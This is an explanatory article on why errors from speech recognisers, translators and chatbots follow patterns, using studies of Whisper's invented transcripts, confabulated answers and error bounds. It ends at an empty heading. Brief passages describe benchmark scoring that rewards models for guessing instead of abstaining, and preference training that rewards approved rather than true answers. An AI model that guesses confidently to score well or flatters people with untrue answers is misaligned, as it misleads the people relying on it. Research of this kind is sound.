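# Why Generative Model Errors Are Semantically Structured Rather Than Random Noise

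## What counts as a structured error, and what random error would look like

A generative model produces text or other content piece by piece, given an input such as a recording, a photograph or a written question. Modern speech recognisers, translation systems, image describers and chatbots all work this way. When they make errors, the output usually still reads well, and its content often has some connection with the input, the task or the model's training data. An error is structured if someone could partly predict its content from those things. A random error would be noise that favours no content over any other.

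In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the same short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, in April 2023 and again in May. In one recording, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts begin with a fairly close mishearing, "Take the bread and add butter", and then add something nobody said. The April transcript continues, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The May transcript continues with instructions to take "2 or 3 sticks" and "dip them both in the mixed egg wash and coat". The two additions share almost no content words, but both are steps in a recipe.

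Koenecke and colleagues describe Whisper's inventions as "different random text on each run", which is right in the sense that the words changed although the recording did not. But "random" can also mean neutral in content, so that a recipe step is no likelier than a line about the weather or a bus timetable. A loaded die is random only in the first sense, because its results vary but it lands on six more often than on other numbers. One recording proves little. This one was found by searching for recordings on which two runs disagreed, so variation was expected, and the recipe theme is partly explained by the speaker's mention of bread and peanut butter. It still shows that invented text can vary from run to run without being neutral in content.

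In question answering too, an error can be arbitrary and still be semantically structured. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off a computer's random draws). They distinguish these from answers that are wrong every time because the training data contained the mistake. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The choice between the two is arbitrary, but the wrong answer is closely related to the right one, since it is a different mutation at the same position in the same protein.

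*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures both kinds of error on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Single answers scatter around a model's own average almost independently, with correlations between -0.010 and +0.032, so this part of the error is random. The average errors on each question are structured, since they correlate across models at about 0.83, or roughly 0.65 by measures that extreme questions distort less.

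### From an input to a sentence

Whisper is a convenient example because its developers published its design. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. The system cuts audio into 30-second segments, and the network's encoder turns the sound into a numerical representation. Its decoder, which they call "an audio-conditional language model", uses the sound and the text so far to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker.

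Some newer systems make those probabilities available. OpenAI's *Create transcription* reference page includes a sample transcript of someone with a sore knee who wants to see the doctor "tomorrow ideally". The word "doctor" has a probability above 99.999% and "ideally" about 56%, but the finished transcript doesn't show this difference.

Each probability combines evidence and a prior. The evidence is how strongly this particular input supports one output over another. The prior is how probable an output is before considering the input, and a model learns it mainly from how often similar content appeared in training. OpenAI's *Whisper* model card suggests that hallucinations happen because the model combines predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. This hypothesis fits the peanut-butter case. After "Take the bread and add butter", another cooking instruction is a likely continuation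 in English, whatever the recording contains.

A hallucination is output content that the input does not support. When there is no source to check against, such as when a chatbot answers a factual question from memory, a hallucination is a fluent false statement. Transcribing "pick" as "take" is an ordinary mishearing, because a sound in the recording caused it. The mixing bowl in the transcript is a hallucination, because nothing in the recording corresponds to it.

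Variation between runs arises when the software picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how freely it can choose something other than the most probable token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Koenecke and colleagues left the temperature at its default of zero, which should have made the transcripts nearly repeatable. But Radford and colleagues built in a fallback that retries at a higher temperature, in steps of 0.2 up to 1.0, if the average log probability of the tokens drops below -1 (a typical token probability of about 37%) or if the text compresses so well that it is probably repetitive. OpenAI documents a similar automatic increase for its transcription service. The fallback probably partly explains why the two transcripts differ. It makes the choice among possible sentences more random, but has no bearing on whether most of those sentences are recipe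 steps.

### Counting errors and weighing them

An error rate is the share of outputs, or of words, that are wrong, with every error counted alike. In speech recognition the standard version is the word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words in the correct transcript. The peanut-butter recording has six words. The April transcript has two substitutions ("take" for "pick", "add" for "peanut") and nine insertions, so its WER is 11/6, or 183%. The May transcript has the same two substitutions and fifteen insertions, so its WER is 283%. By this measure the May transcript is far worse, though readers would probably not mind the egg wash more than the mixing bowl. WER is undefined for a recording with no speech, because *N* is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts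 in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore does not use WER for such recordings and counts any text as a hallucination.

An error's severity is how much damage it does if someone relies on it. Word error rate (WER) does not measure severity, since it counts one deletion whether a transcript drops "not" from "do not resuscitate" or "very" from "very tired". Radford and colleagues found that WER also penalises harmless differences of style, and that standardising contractions, spacing and the like before scoring cut WER by up to half on several datasets.

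### The random-noise hypothesis

Practical guides to language software usually divide errors into two kinds. Patterson, South and colleagues (2026), in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, call errors systematic when they share a cause, such as a term missing from a dictionary, and random when they have no common root, such as novel misspellings. They advise developers to describe and document random error, then decide whether the remaining error rate is tolerable. They add that hallucination "fits neither type", since the model generates it independently of what the source text contains. But independence from the source doesn't rule out a systematic cause, because the text can still be predictable from something else, such as the training data.

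The advice to accept a small residual error rate makes sense if the errors behave like noise. In testable form, the random-noise hypothesis holds that errors are independent of one another, are spread evenly over the possible contents, and are no worse on average than chance would make them.

Independence has an exact consequence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same false claims and wrongly accept them at rates $a$ and $b$. The share of false claims that both accept is

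$$ab + r\sqrt{ab(1-a)(1-b)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, $r$ is zero and only the product $ab$ remains. Models with error rates of 10% and 5% should then accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If every error of the better model is also an error of the worse one, the figure is 5%, ten times as high, with no change in either model's accuracy. A correlation of 0.25, which is about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text outputs of pairs of models, already gives 2.1%.

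A fair definition of random error spreads errors evenly over the outputs that could pass for answers, since spreading them over every possible string of tokens would predict gibberish, which is clearly not what chatbots' mistakes look like. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, two models that both fail should pick the same option one time in three. Free text has no such list of options, so researchers have to construct the chance comparison themselves. *HACK* (2025) does this with a permutation test. For each wording of the prompt, it finds the set of questions on which a model makes high-certainty errors, then compares how much these sets overlap with how much randomly drawn sets do. The real sets overlapped more than chance would plausibly explain (p < 0.008). The test only covers which questions the model gets wrong, so the wrong answers themselves could still be randomly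 spread.

"No worse than chance" also needs a baseline, and the natural one is the severity of the same model's correct outputs in the same setting.

### Five properties, each with its own measurement

People often reject the random-noise hypothesis in a single step. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* describes Whisper's inventions as "systematic rather than random", citing earlier findings that they are more common in recordings with long pauses, that they often consist of stock phrases, and that many could do harm. Each finding may be sound, but the first concerns when errors happen, the second how narrow their range is, and the third how bad they are. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Leaving aside the question of when errors happen, their content can have at least five properties:

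| Property of the errors | Measurement | What content-neutral noise would give |
|---|---|---|
| They are fluent | Share of wrong outputs that readers judge well formed | Mostly broken text, if the noise acts on single tokens |
| They concentrate on few contents | Share of all errors held by the ten most common wrong outputs | About ten divided by the number of possible wrong outputs |
| They lean towards content frequent in training | Training frequency of the wrong output, compared with that of the right answer and of other possible wrong ones | No relation |
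| They recur across runs or models | Repeat rate: how often a second run or model that also errs gives the same wrong output | Matches at the rate of chance |
| They lean towards severe content | Average severity of wrong outputs, compared with that of correct outputs in the same setting | No difference |

Fluency is the easiest to establish and probably the least informative, since a model that has learned to predict well-formed text will produce it whether or not the content is right. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, tested 14 models on programming tasks in the language Rust and found that their code referred to software packages ("crates") that do not exist. The code looks plausible, and one of the reported errors, treating part of Rust's standard library as an outside package, is a mistake a human beginner might make. Errors only tend to be fluent, however.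 One passage that Whisper invented contains the string "they'reautreally ill".

The most extreme concentration of errors appears in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026), which tests whether models can recover internet addresses from deliberately obscured program code. A single address that was not in the code, 192.168.17.101, made up 206 of the false positives, or over 95%. Gemini invented addresses in 4.8% of queries and the other four models in fewer than 0.25%, so this error was very largely Gemini's. *Hyperphantasia* (2025) reports a similar pattern for puzzles that use seven-segment digits, like those on a digital clock. LLaVA-OneVision 7B answered 123 on 50 of 100 easy puzzles, while the most common answer from Qwen VL 2.5 7B was 012. Errors can therefore be very concentrated within each model even when different models make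 different errors.

A high top-ten share also needs something to stand next to, because correct outputs cluster too. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, had three leading models assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Without a lookup tool, between 11% and 19% of the codes did not exist. A few invented codes came up often and a long tail came up a few times each, but the real codes had a similar long-tailed distribution. (The researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, which matters more for their accuracy rankings than for this pattern.)

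The same experiment found almost no correlation (-0.04) between how common a medical concept is and how often models invented a code for it. This is weak evidence against a link with training frequency, because Born and colleagues measured the frequency of the concept the model should have coded, while the property concerns the frequency of the wrong output. They also counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries instead of the training data, because outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data. Changing the training data is a better test, where someone can do it. During Whisper's development, Radford and colleagues noticed that the models wrote down plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers. Many training transcripts included speakers' names, and the behaviour stopped after a short round of further training on transcripts without them. This links a kind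 of content to the training data, though it does not show whether the invented names were common ones.

How often an error recurs depends on what counts as the same error. In the peanut-butter case, the repeat rate is 0% whether the wording or the meaning has to match, since combining butter and dipping sticks are different acts, but it is 100% if only the theme has to match. Farquhar and colleagues compare meanings, grouping two answers together if each implies the other. Under any of these definitions, the rate can differ sharply between models. On the prompts that the models LLaDA and Dream both got wrong in *The Detectability Gap* (2026), LLaDA mostly repeated one wrong answer over three runs 69.8% of the time, and Dream did so 19.1% of the time. Agreement between different models can be even higher. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a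 question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That could reflect similar training, an unusually tempting wrong option, or a mistake in the answer key.

Omitting the comparison with correct output is most misleading when judging the severity of errors. Suppose a third of the invented sentences in a set of court transcripts mention violence. Court hearings often deal with violence, and if a third of the correctly transcribed sentences mention it too, the errors lean no further towards violence than the hearings do. They might still be very harmful, since an invented assault in a court record is serious whatever the baseline. The count for invented sentences is therefore enough to support a claim that the errors are harmful, but a claim that they lean towards harm also needs the count for correct sentences.

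## How a model's expectations fill in for weak evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows how a prior and evidence combine:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto p(\text{output}) \times p(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$$

The left side is the probability of an output given the input. On the right, $p(\text{output})$ is the prior, and $p(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$ measures the evidence as the probability of this input if that output were correct. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The missing constant is the same for every output, so it cancels when comparing two of them, and the odds between them are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their evidence terms.

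Suppose a speech recogniser has to choose between "thanks for watching" and "thanks for waiting", and its training makes the first phrase 40 times as probable as the second before any audio arrives. (All the numbers here are invented.) The speaker says "thanks for waiting". Clear audio might favour the true phrase by 1000 to 1. The combined odds are then 1000 to 40, or 25 to 1, and the true phrase is about 96% probable. If the audio is muffled and favours the true phrase by only 5 to 1, the combined odds are 40 to 5, or 8 to 1, against it, and the wrong phrase is about 89% probable. The audio would have to favour the true phrase by more than 40 to 1 to outweigh the model's initial expectation.

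Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next piece, then outputs the wrong phrase on every run. If the software instead drew at random according to the probabilities, the right phrase would appear in about one run in nine.

If muffled audio never favours either phrase in this example by more than 5 to 1, the recogniser transcribes every muffled recording of either phrase as "thanks for watching", so its errors only replace the rare phrase with the common one. As long as people use the two phrases in the training proportions, it is wrong about one muffled recording in 41, and no other rule would do better. In a call centre where staff say "thanks for waiting" all day, the same recogniser would be wrong about nearly every muffled recording.

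Speech recognisers, translators and chatbots learn the left side of the formula directly, without looking up a prior and the evidence and multiplying the two. The formula therefore describes their behaviour, not a computation they perform. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that Bayesian models can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, partly because its departures from the ideal show what still needs explaining. The approximation can be rough. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, for the probabilities of logically related events, its answers systematically broke the rules of probability theory.

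### Where the evidence gets lost

Under this formula, a silent recording should overwhelmingly favour an empty transcript, because silence is very improbable if someone said "thanks for watching" and very probable if nobody spoke. But a network can learn this only from silent recordings paired with empty transcripts. If its training data contain few examples with empty transcripts, an empty output has a low prior, and the network also learns little about which sounds should lead to one. The network is then likely to output some text, and the prior largely determines which text.

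Evidence can also be weak inside a network when the input is clear. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, trained an English–German system on 4.5 million sentence pairs from a standard news translation dataset and ran it on transcripts of TED talks. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no wording with the human version, and 652 of the 7,883 test sentences met this criterion. They measured how well a simple add-on could predict the correct translated words from the network's internal representation of the source sentence. Accuracy was 39.0% over all the talks and 28.6% on the hallucinated sentences when the add-on used the embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before any further processing. It was 43.4% and 31.5% after the last encoder layer, so most of the gap was already present in the embeddings.

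Some of that gap may come from how Yan and colleagues picked the sentences, since one with a very free human translation would count as a hallucination by their measure and also score badly on the word test. They found a second weak spot in cross-attention, the part of the decoder that draws on the source sentence, because the gap nearly vanished when they removed cross-attention from a decoder layer. In the last layer, though, removing it cut accuracy to about 5% on both sets of sentences, which is too low for much of a gap to appear. The study is reasonable evidence that hallucinated translations are associated with a poorly represented source, but weaker evidence about the cause. Researchers have since measured the source's contribution to a translation more directly.

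### The objective, the decoder and the first few words

Most of a language model's training consists of pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a large corpus. Pretraining minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a training text and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Every term rewards agreement with the corpus and none refers to truth, as Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, point out, so a frequent falsehood can outrank a rare fact. Later stages of training change this only partly. Training on people's preferences, for example, rewards the answers that people are likely to approve of, and these need not be true.

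Decoding then strengthens any lean in the probabilities. Greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps several candidate sequences and returns the most probable, both favor probable outputs, whether those are probable because the input supports them or because they are common. In the invented example, the wrong phrase had a probability of 89%, and greedy decoding chose it 100% of the time.

A model's earlier output affects what it writes next. During training, it predicts each token from the preceding tokens in a reference text, but in use it predicts from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A speech recogniser that has just written "thanks for watching" may add "please subscribe", even if the speaker has stopped talking, because the two phrases often occur together. An error snowballs when later errors build on it in this way. The common explanation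 of snowballing in chatbots is that the model could have answered correctly, but its first wrong statement committed it to a wrong answer. Some experiments support this for facts that models can recall when asked separately.

### Why error-free training data still lead to errors

A model can make errors even if its training data contains no falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. They then proved that pretraining should be expected to produce such errors.

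The proof relates generating statements to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Take all the plausible statements and divide them into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ members. The judging task is an even mix of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and errors, drawn evenly from $E$. Any language model can act as the judge if one accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects the rest. The bound is

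$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the model's error rate when it generates statements, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid?") is its error rate when it classifies statements as valid or invalid. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

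The factor of two comes from the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above $1/|E|$, while the error makes up at most $1/(2|E|)$ of the judging task. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error. The judge rejects valid statements when the model gives them too little probability. When $\delta$ is small, the total probability the model gives to rejected statements must nearly match their share of the training distribution. The valid ones can hold at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, because each holds no more than $1/|E|$, so the rest must go to errors.

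For a birthday that never appears in the training data, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no evidence about the date gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the right date, which makes up half of the judging task, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which matches the model's actual error rate to one decimal place.

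A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be badly miscalibrated, since training text usually contains an answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) shows why pretraining leads away from this solution. If the miscalibration $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down can lower the training loss, so training that minimises the loss tends to make $\delta$ small. This result holds even when the training data contains many examples of "I don't know", so adding more of them is not a complete cure, at least during pretraining. Later training can make a model less calibrated in this sense, which is necessary for a chatbot to avoid hallucinating.

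The errors should be most common for facts that follow no pattern and rarely appear. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample that had appeared only once to estimate the total probability of things not yet seen. If many birthdays appear once in the corpus, many others probably don't appear at all. As a rule of thumb, when 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The correction terms matter for smaller corpora. If $\delta$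 is zero, the 20% becomes about 19% with a billion training examples but only 8% with a million. An earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala has a similar limit. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this bound becomes vacuous when the corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one assumes something about how probable individual facts are.

Country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, and models rarely get them wrong, as the theory would suggest. Errors in book and article references fit the theory less well. Publications usually appear in several places, such as web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented references. This doesn't contradict a lower bound, but it means something else causes those errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles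 than a database.

The theory explains more about how often models err than about what their errors contain. In the first bound, err is the total probability of all wrong statements, whether it falls on many of them or a few. The second bound assumes that each correct answer was drawn evenly from the possible ones, so no answer is more likely in advance than another. For most real questions, some answers are more likely. If someone asks which sport an unknown athlete plays, football is a better guess than fencing, and a calibrated model will give it more probability. Explaining which wrong answers a model gives therefore requires its prior as well as the bounds, which explain why it errs.

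### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to leave such gaps empty, but the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes far more errors. It answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains.

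Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining loses none, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. They tested this on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, Gemini's from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised every model's score, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. With stated penalties of three or nine points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

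The experiment shows that scoring can change which safeguards look worthwhile. It doesn't show that scoring made these models guess. Testing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

Abstention helps less when the prior is strong. In the invented example, a recogniser that abstains when its top probability is below 75% would still output "thanks for watching", which has a probability of 89%. That policy is sound on average, because in the training proportions eight out of nine recordings with this sound are of the common phrase, but the ninth speaker gets a confident error. Running the recogniser again on the same recording wouldn't help that speaker, since greedy decoding gives the same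 wrong phrase both times.

### Testing the account by changing one part

Explanations of hallucination often attribute it to a model's structure and treat flawed or sparse data as a factor that merely worsens it. Sadi and colleagues tested this account with two experiments. The first concerns attention, the component most language models use to draw information from earlier tokens. The common criticism of attention is that it retrieves whatever is associated with the current text without checking whether it is valid.

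Sadi and colleagues compared five pairs of models, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each pair has a Pythia model, which uses attention, and a Mamba model, which instead uses a state-space component that carries forward a running summary of the text. Both families used the same training corpus and tokenizer. The researchers tested the models on 111 facts, about half of them national capitals. They placed a false version of each fact, such as Sydney as the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements in texts of 9 or 31 lines, then asked the models about it.

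At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the planted falsehood on 650 of 666 items and Mamba on 566. The gap was much larger at 1.4 billion parameters, where Pythia repeated it on 648 items and Mamba on 186. When Mamba didn't repeat the falsehood, it mostly gave the true answer. Failure to read the planted line is unlikely to explain the gap, because Mamba could usually read it. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba gave the right answer on seven of the eight facts that it could answer only from a true planted line in the longer text. A difference in what the models knew is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap remained on facts that both models in a pair answered correctly with no text. The smallest pair often failed the reading check, so Sadi and colleagues don't interpret its results.

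It is debatable whether repeating the planted line is an error. Each prompt began with two worked examples that called for an answer only from the text, so Pythia was largely following instructions. Pythia followed the evidence in the prompt almost regardless of its prior, while Mamba relied on its prior more often. Relying on the prior helps when the text is false, but it would be a fault in transcription or translation, where the output should follow the input.

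Mamba's other results fit this reading, since the models tended to follow their priors when the evidence was weaker or the prior was stronger. The largest model repeated the falsehood on 93.7% of items with the short texts and 76.3% with the long ones, in which the planted line was probably harder to retrieve. Across the four larger pairs, Mamba accepted a false capital in the long texts 67% of the time but a false author only 35% of the time. Sadi and colleagues attribute this difference to how strongly a title such as *Pride and Prejudice* is associated with its author's name in ordinary text.

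When the models had no text to read, the swap made no detectable difference. The two largest models each answered 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. Scores this low could hide a smaller effect of attention on recall. The two families also differ in more than attention. None of the paired models was trained beyond pretraining, so the result may not carry over to current chatbots.

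The second experiment tested snowballing in three chatbots, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. Sadi and colleagues collected 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. They replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the continuations were about as long as before.

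The models had committed to a wrong fact, but they had no correct answer to suppress. When asked the question on its own, they were right in only 2 of the 111 cases. If the first mistake had kept them from recalling the truth, replacing it with the correct fact should also have helped more than replacing it with another wrong one. Instead, 60.8% of the continuations were free of errors with a different wrong fact and 54.6% with the correct one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

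Later errors may have dropped because the later claims built on the original fact, which was changed, or because those claims were separate inventions that happen to be rarer after the new wording. Selection probably contributed too, because the sample contained only answers that already had follow-on claims, and almost any change to such answers might reduce their errors. The questions were also deliberately obscure, so the older explanation of snowballing may still hold for facts that a model can recall.

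These results are consistent with parts of the structural account. The component that combines information across the text affects how readily a false statement in the input reaches the output, and the first fact a model states affects what follows. The claim that snowballing suppresses a known truth failed on these questions. The idea that data only amplify errors also failed, because here the first error came from missing knowledge. Sadi and colleagues didn't test the training objective directly. They describe a test of whether a model's wrong answers match the more frequent alternative but didn't run it, so their experiments don't test the account's main prediction about the content of errors.

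### How a model comes to answer at all

A model that lacks a fact could still abstain if its internal activity indicated that the fact was missing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many directions, often with a recognisable meaning. One direction was active for names the model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another was active for unfamiliar names, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown and the made-up film *20 Angry Men*.

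These directions affect behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" direction in the smaller chat model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The added signals were about twice as large as the model's ordinary activity at that point, so the directions may matter less in normal use. Strengthening the "unknown" direction also weakened the attention to the name that later parts of the network normally use to retrieve facts about it. If the model answers anyway, it probably relies less on the name and more on what is common for that type of question. Recognising a name also doesn't guarantee that the model has the fact requested.

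Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, have since examined why such signals often fail to stop an answer. They tested ten models from five families on questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text was missing. Just before each response began, they took the model's score for its highest-scoring non-abstaining word and subtracted its score for the highest-scoring abstaining word, such as the start of "I don't know". A positive difference means that the model favours answering, and the sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had some signal that separated the two. But on average it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

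In all ten models, the components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which often acted too late and too weakly to reverse the lean towards answering. When Nguyen and colleagues enormously amplified the answering components, wrongful abstentions almost disappeared, but amplifying the abstaining components in the same way left many wrongful answers in place. However, removing the answering components also pushed the models towards answering, so these components do more than promote an answer. They seem to help separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

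The study covers only questions that a model should decline, so it leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. On the questions it covers, the models held more useful information than their behaviour showed. A small classifier using these components' activity was right about whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models' own leaning, and it cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%.

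## Speech recognition: sentences written over silence

A speech recogniser abstains by returning an empty transcript. Recordings without speech are the simplest test of whether it can, because any word in the output is a hallucination. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave 301,317 such recordings to large-v3, one of the largest versions of Whisper. Most came from public collections of sound clips, from which they had removed all music and everything labelled as speech, singing or another human voice. They added 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise. They set the temperature to zero, so the variety in the results comes from the recordings and not from random sampling.

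Whisper wrote words for 121,378 of the recordings, or 40.3%. After collapsing repeated phrases, Barański and colleagues counted 41,231 distinct outputs. Only 1,270 of these occurred more than once, but they made up 67% of all the hallucinations. The ten most common were:

| Output | Share of all hallucinations |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8% |
| thanks for watching | 10.3% |
| so | 3.8% |
| thank you for watching | 2.6% |
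| the | 2.5% |
| you | 2.2% |
| oh | 1.8% |
| okay | 0.9% |
| I'm sorry | 0.8% |
| oh my god | 0.7% |

Together they account for half of the hallucinations. If all 41,231 outputs had been equally likely, any ten would have accounted for about 0.02%.

The remaining third of the hallucinations consists of 39,961 texts that occurred once each. These make up 97% of the distinct texts, but a hallucination picked at random will probably be one that occurred more than once. One can therefore accurately describe Whisper's hallucinations as a small set of stock phrases or as highly varied, depending on whether one counts occurrences or distinct texts.

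Several of the recurring texts look like they came from online videos. Besides thanks to viewers, Whisper produced "subtitles by the amara org community" (0.46% of hallucinations) and, more rarely, "hello everyone welcome to my channel". Barański and colleagues conclude that training on video transcripts is a strong reason for the narrow range of hallucinations.

How common these phrases are in English does not seem to explain how often Whisper writes them. Barański and colleagues scored each phrase with a separate English language model. That model gave "the" a far higher probability than "thank you", yet Whisper wrote "thank you" ten times as often. Whisper also wrote the subtitle credit almost as often as "uh", although the model gave the credit a vastly lower probability. Whisper's output probably reflects how often the phrases appear in its own training text.

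### What the recording still contributes

Some of the hallucinated text is related to the sound in the recording. "Meow" made up 0.48% of the hallucinations, and animal sounds were the most likely to trigger repetition. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* lists similar cases. A barking dog produced "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn produced "the train is coming up", but a jackhammer produced "thank you".

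Barański and colleagues tested how far the sound determines the text by cutting or extending 200 of their recordings to set lengths. Whisper wrote words for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. Hallucinations from the altered recordings matched the text from the originals only 18% to 31% of the time, so a given sound doesn't always produce the same sentence.

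Clip length also affected which text appeared. The 30 most common phrases made up about 84% of the hallucinations at one second and at thirty seconds, but only 47% at ten and twenty. The one-second result fits the idea that the model relies on its prior when the evidence is weak. Whisper pads every input to 30 seconds (Zolkepli, 2026, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*), so the input for a one-second clip is nearly all silence. The thirty-second result is harder to explain this way because those clips are full of sound. Barański and colleagues suspect it is related to the extra rules Whisper's software applies when a recording reaches the end of the 30-second window.

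They then added silence or other sounds to 80 short clips of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Using a narrower measure that counted only repetition and phrases from a list of common hallucinations, they found hallucinations in 17% of the clips with added silence and 21% of those with added sounds. Whisper produced the listed phrases more often when the added audio was silence, which holds no information. These phrases appeared in 68% of the hallucinations after added silence but only 22% after added sounds, where repetition was much more common.

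A more thorough search for the most probable transcript increased hallucinations. With greedy decoding, 19.5% of the clips with sounds added before or after the speech produced hallucinations. Beam search raised this to 28.0% with three candidates and 28.2% with five. When the added sounds also overlapped the speech, the rate rose from 20.3% with greedy decoding to 37.4% with five candidates.

In the clips without overlap, the increase came almost entirely from stock phrases. The share of all transcripts with a listed phrase rose from about 5% to 15%, while the share with repetition stayed at about 15%. A short, familiar phrase can have a high total probability even if its first word isn't the most probable one, so beam search may find it where greedy decoding doesn't. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

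### Invented sentences in real interviews

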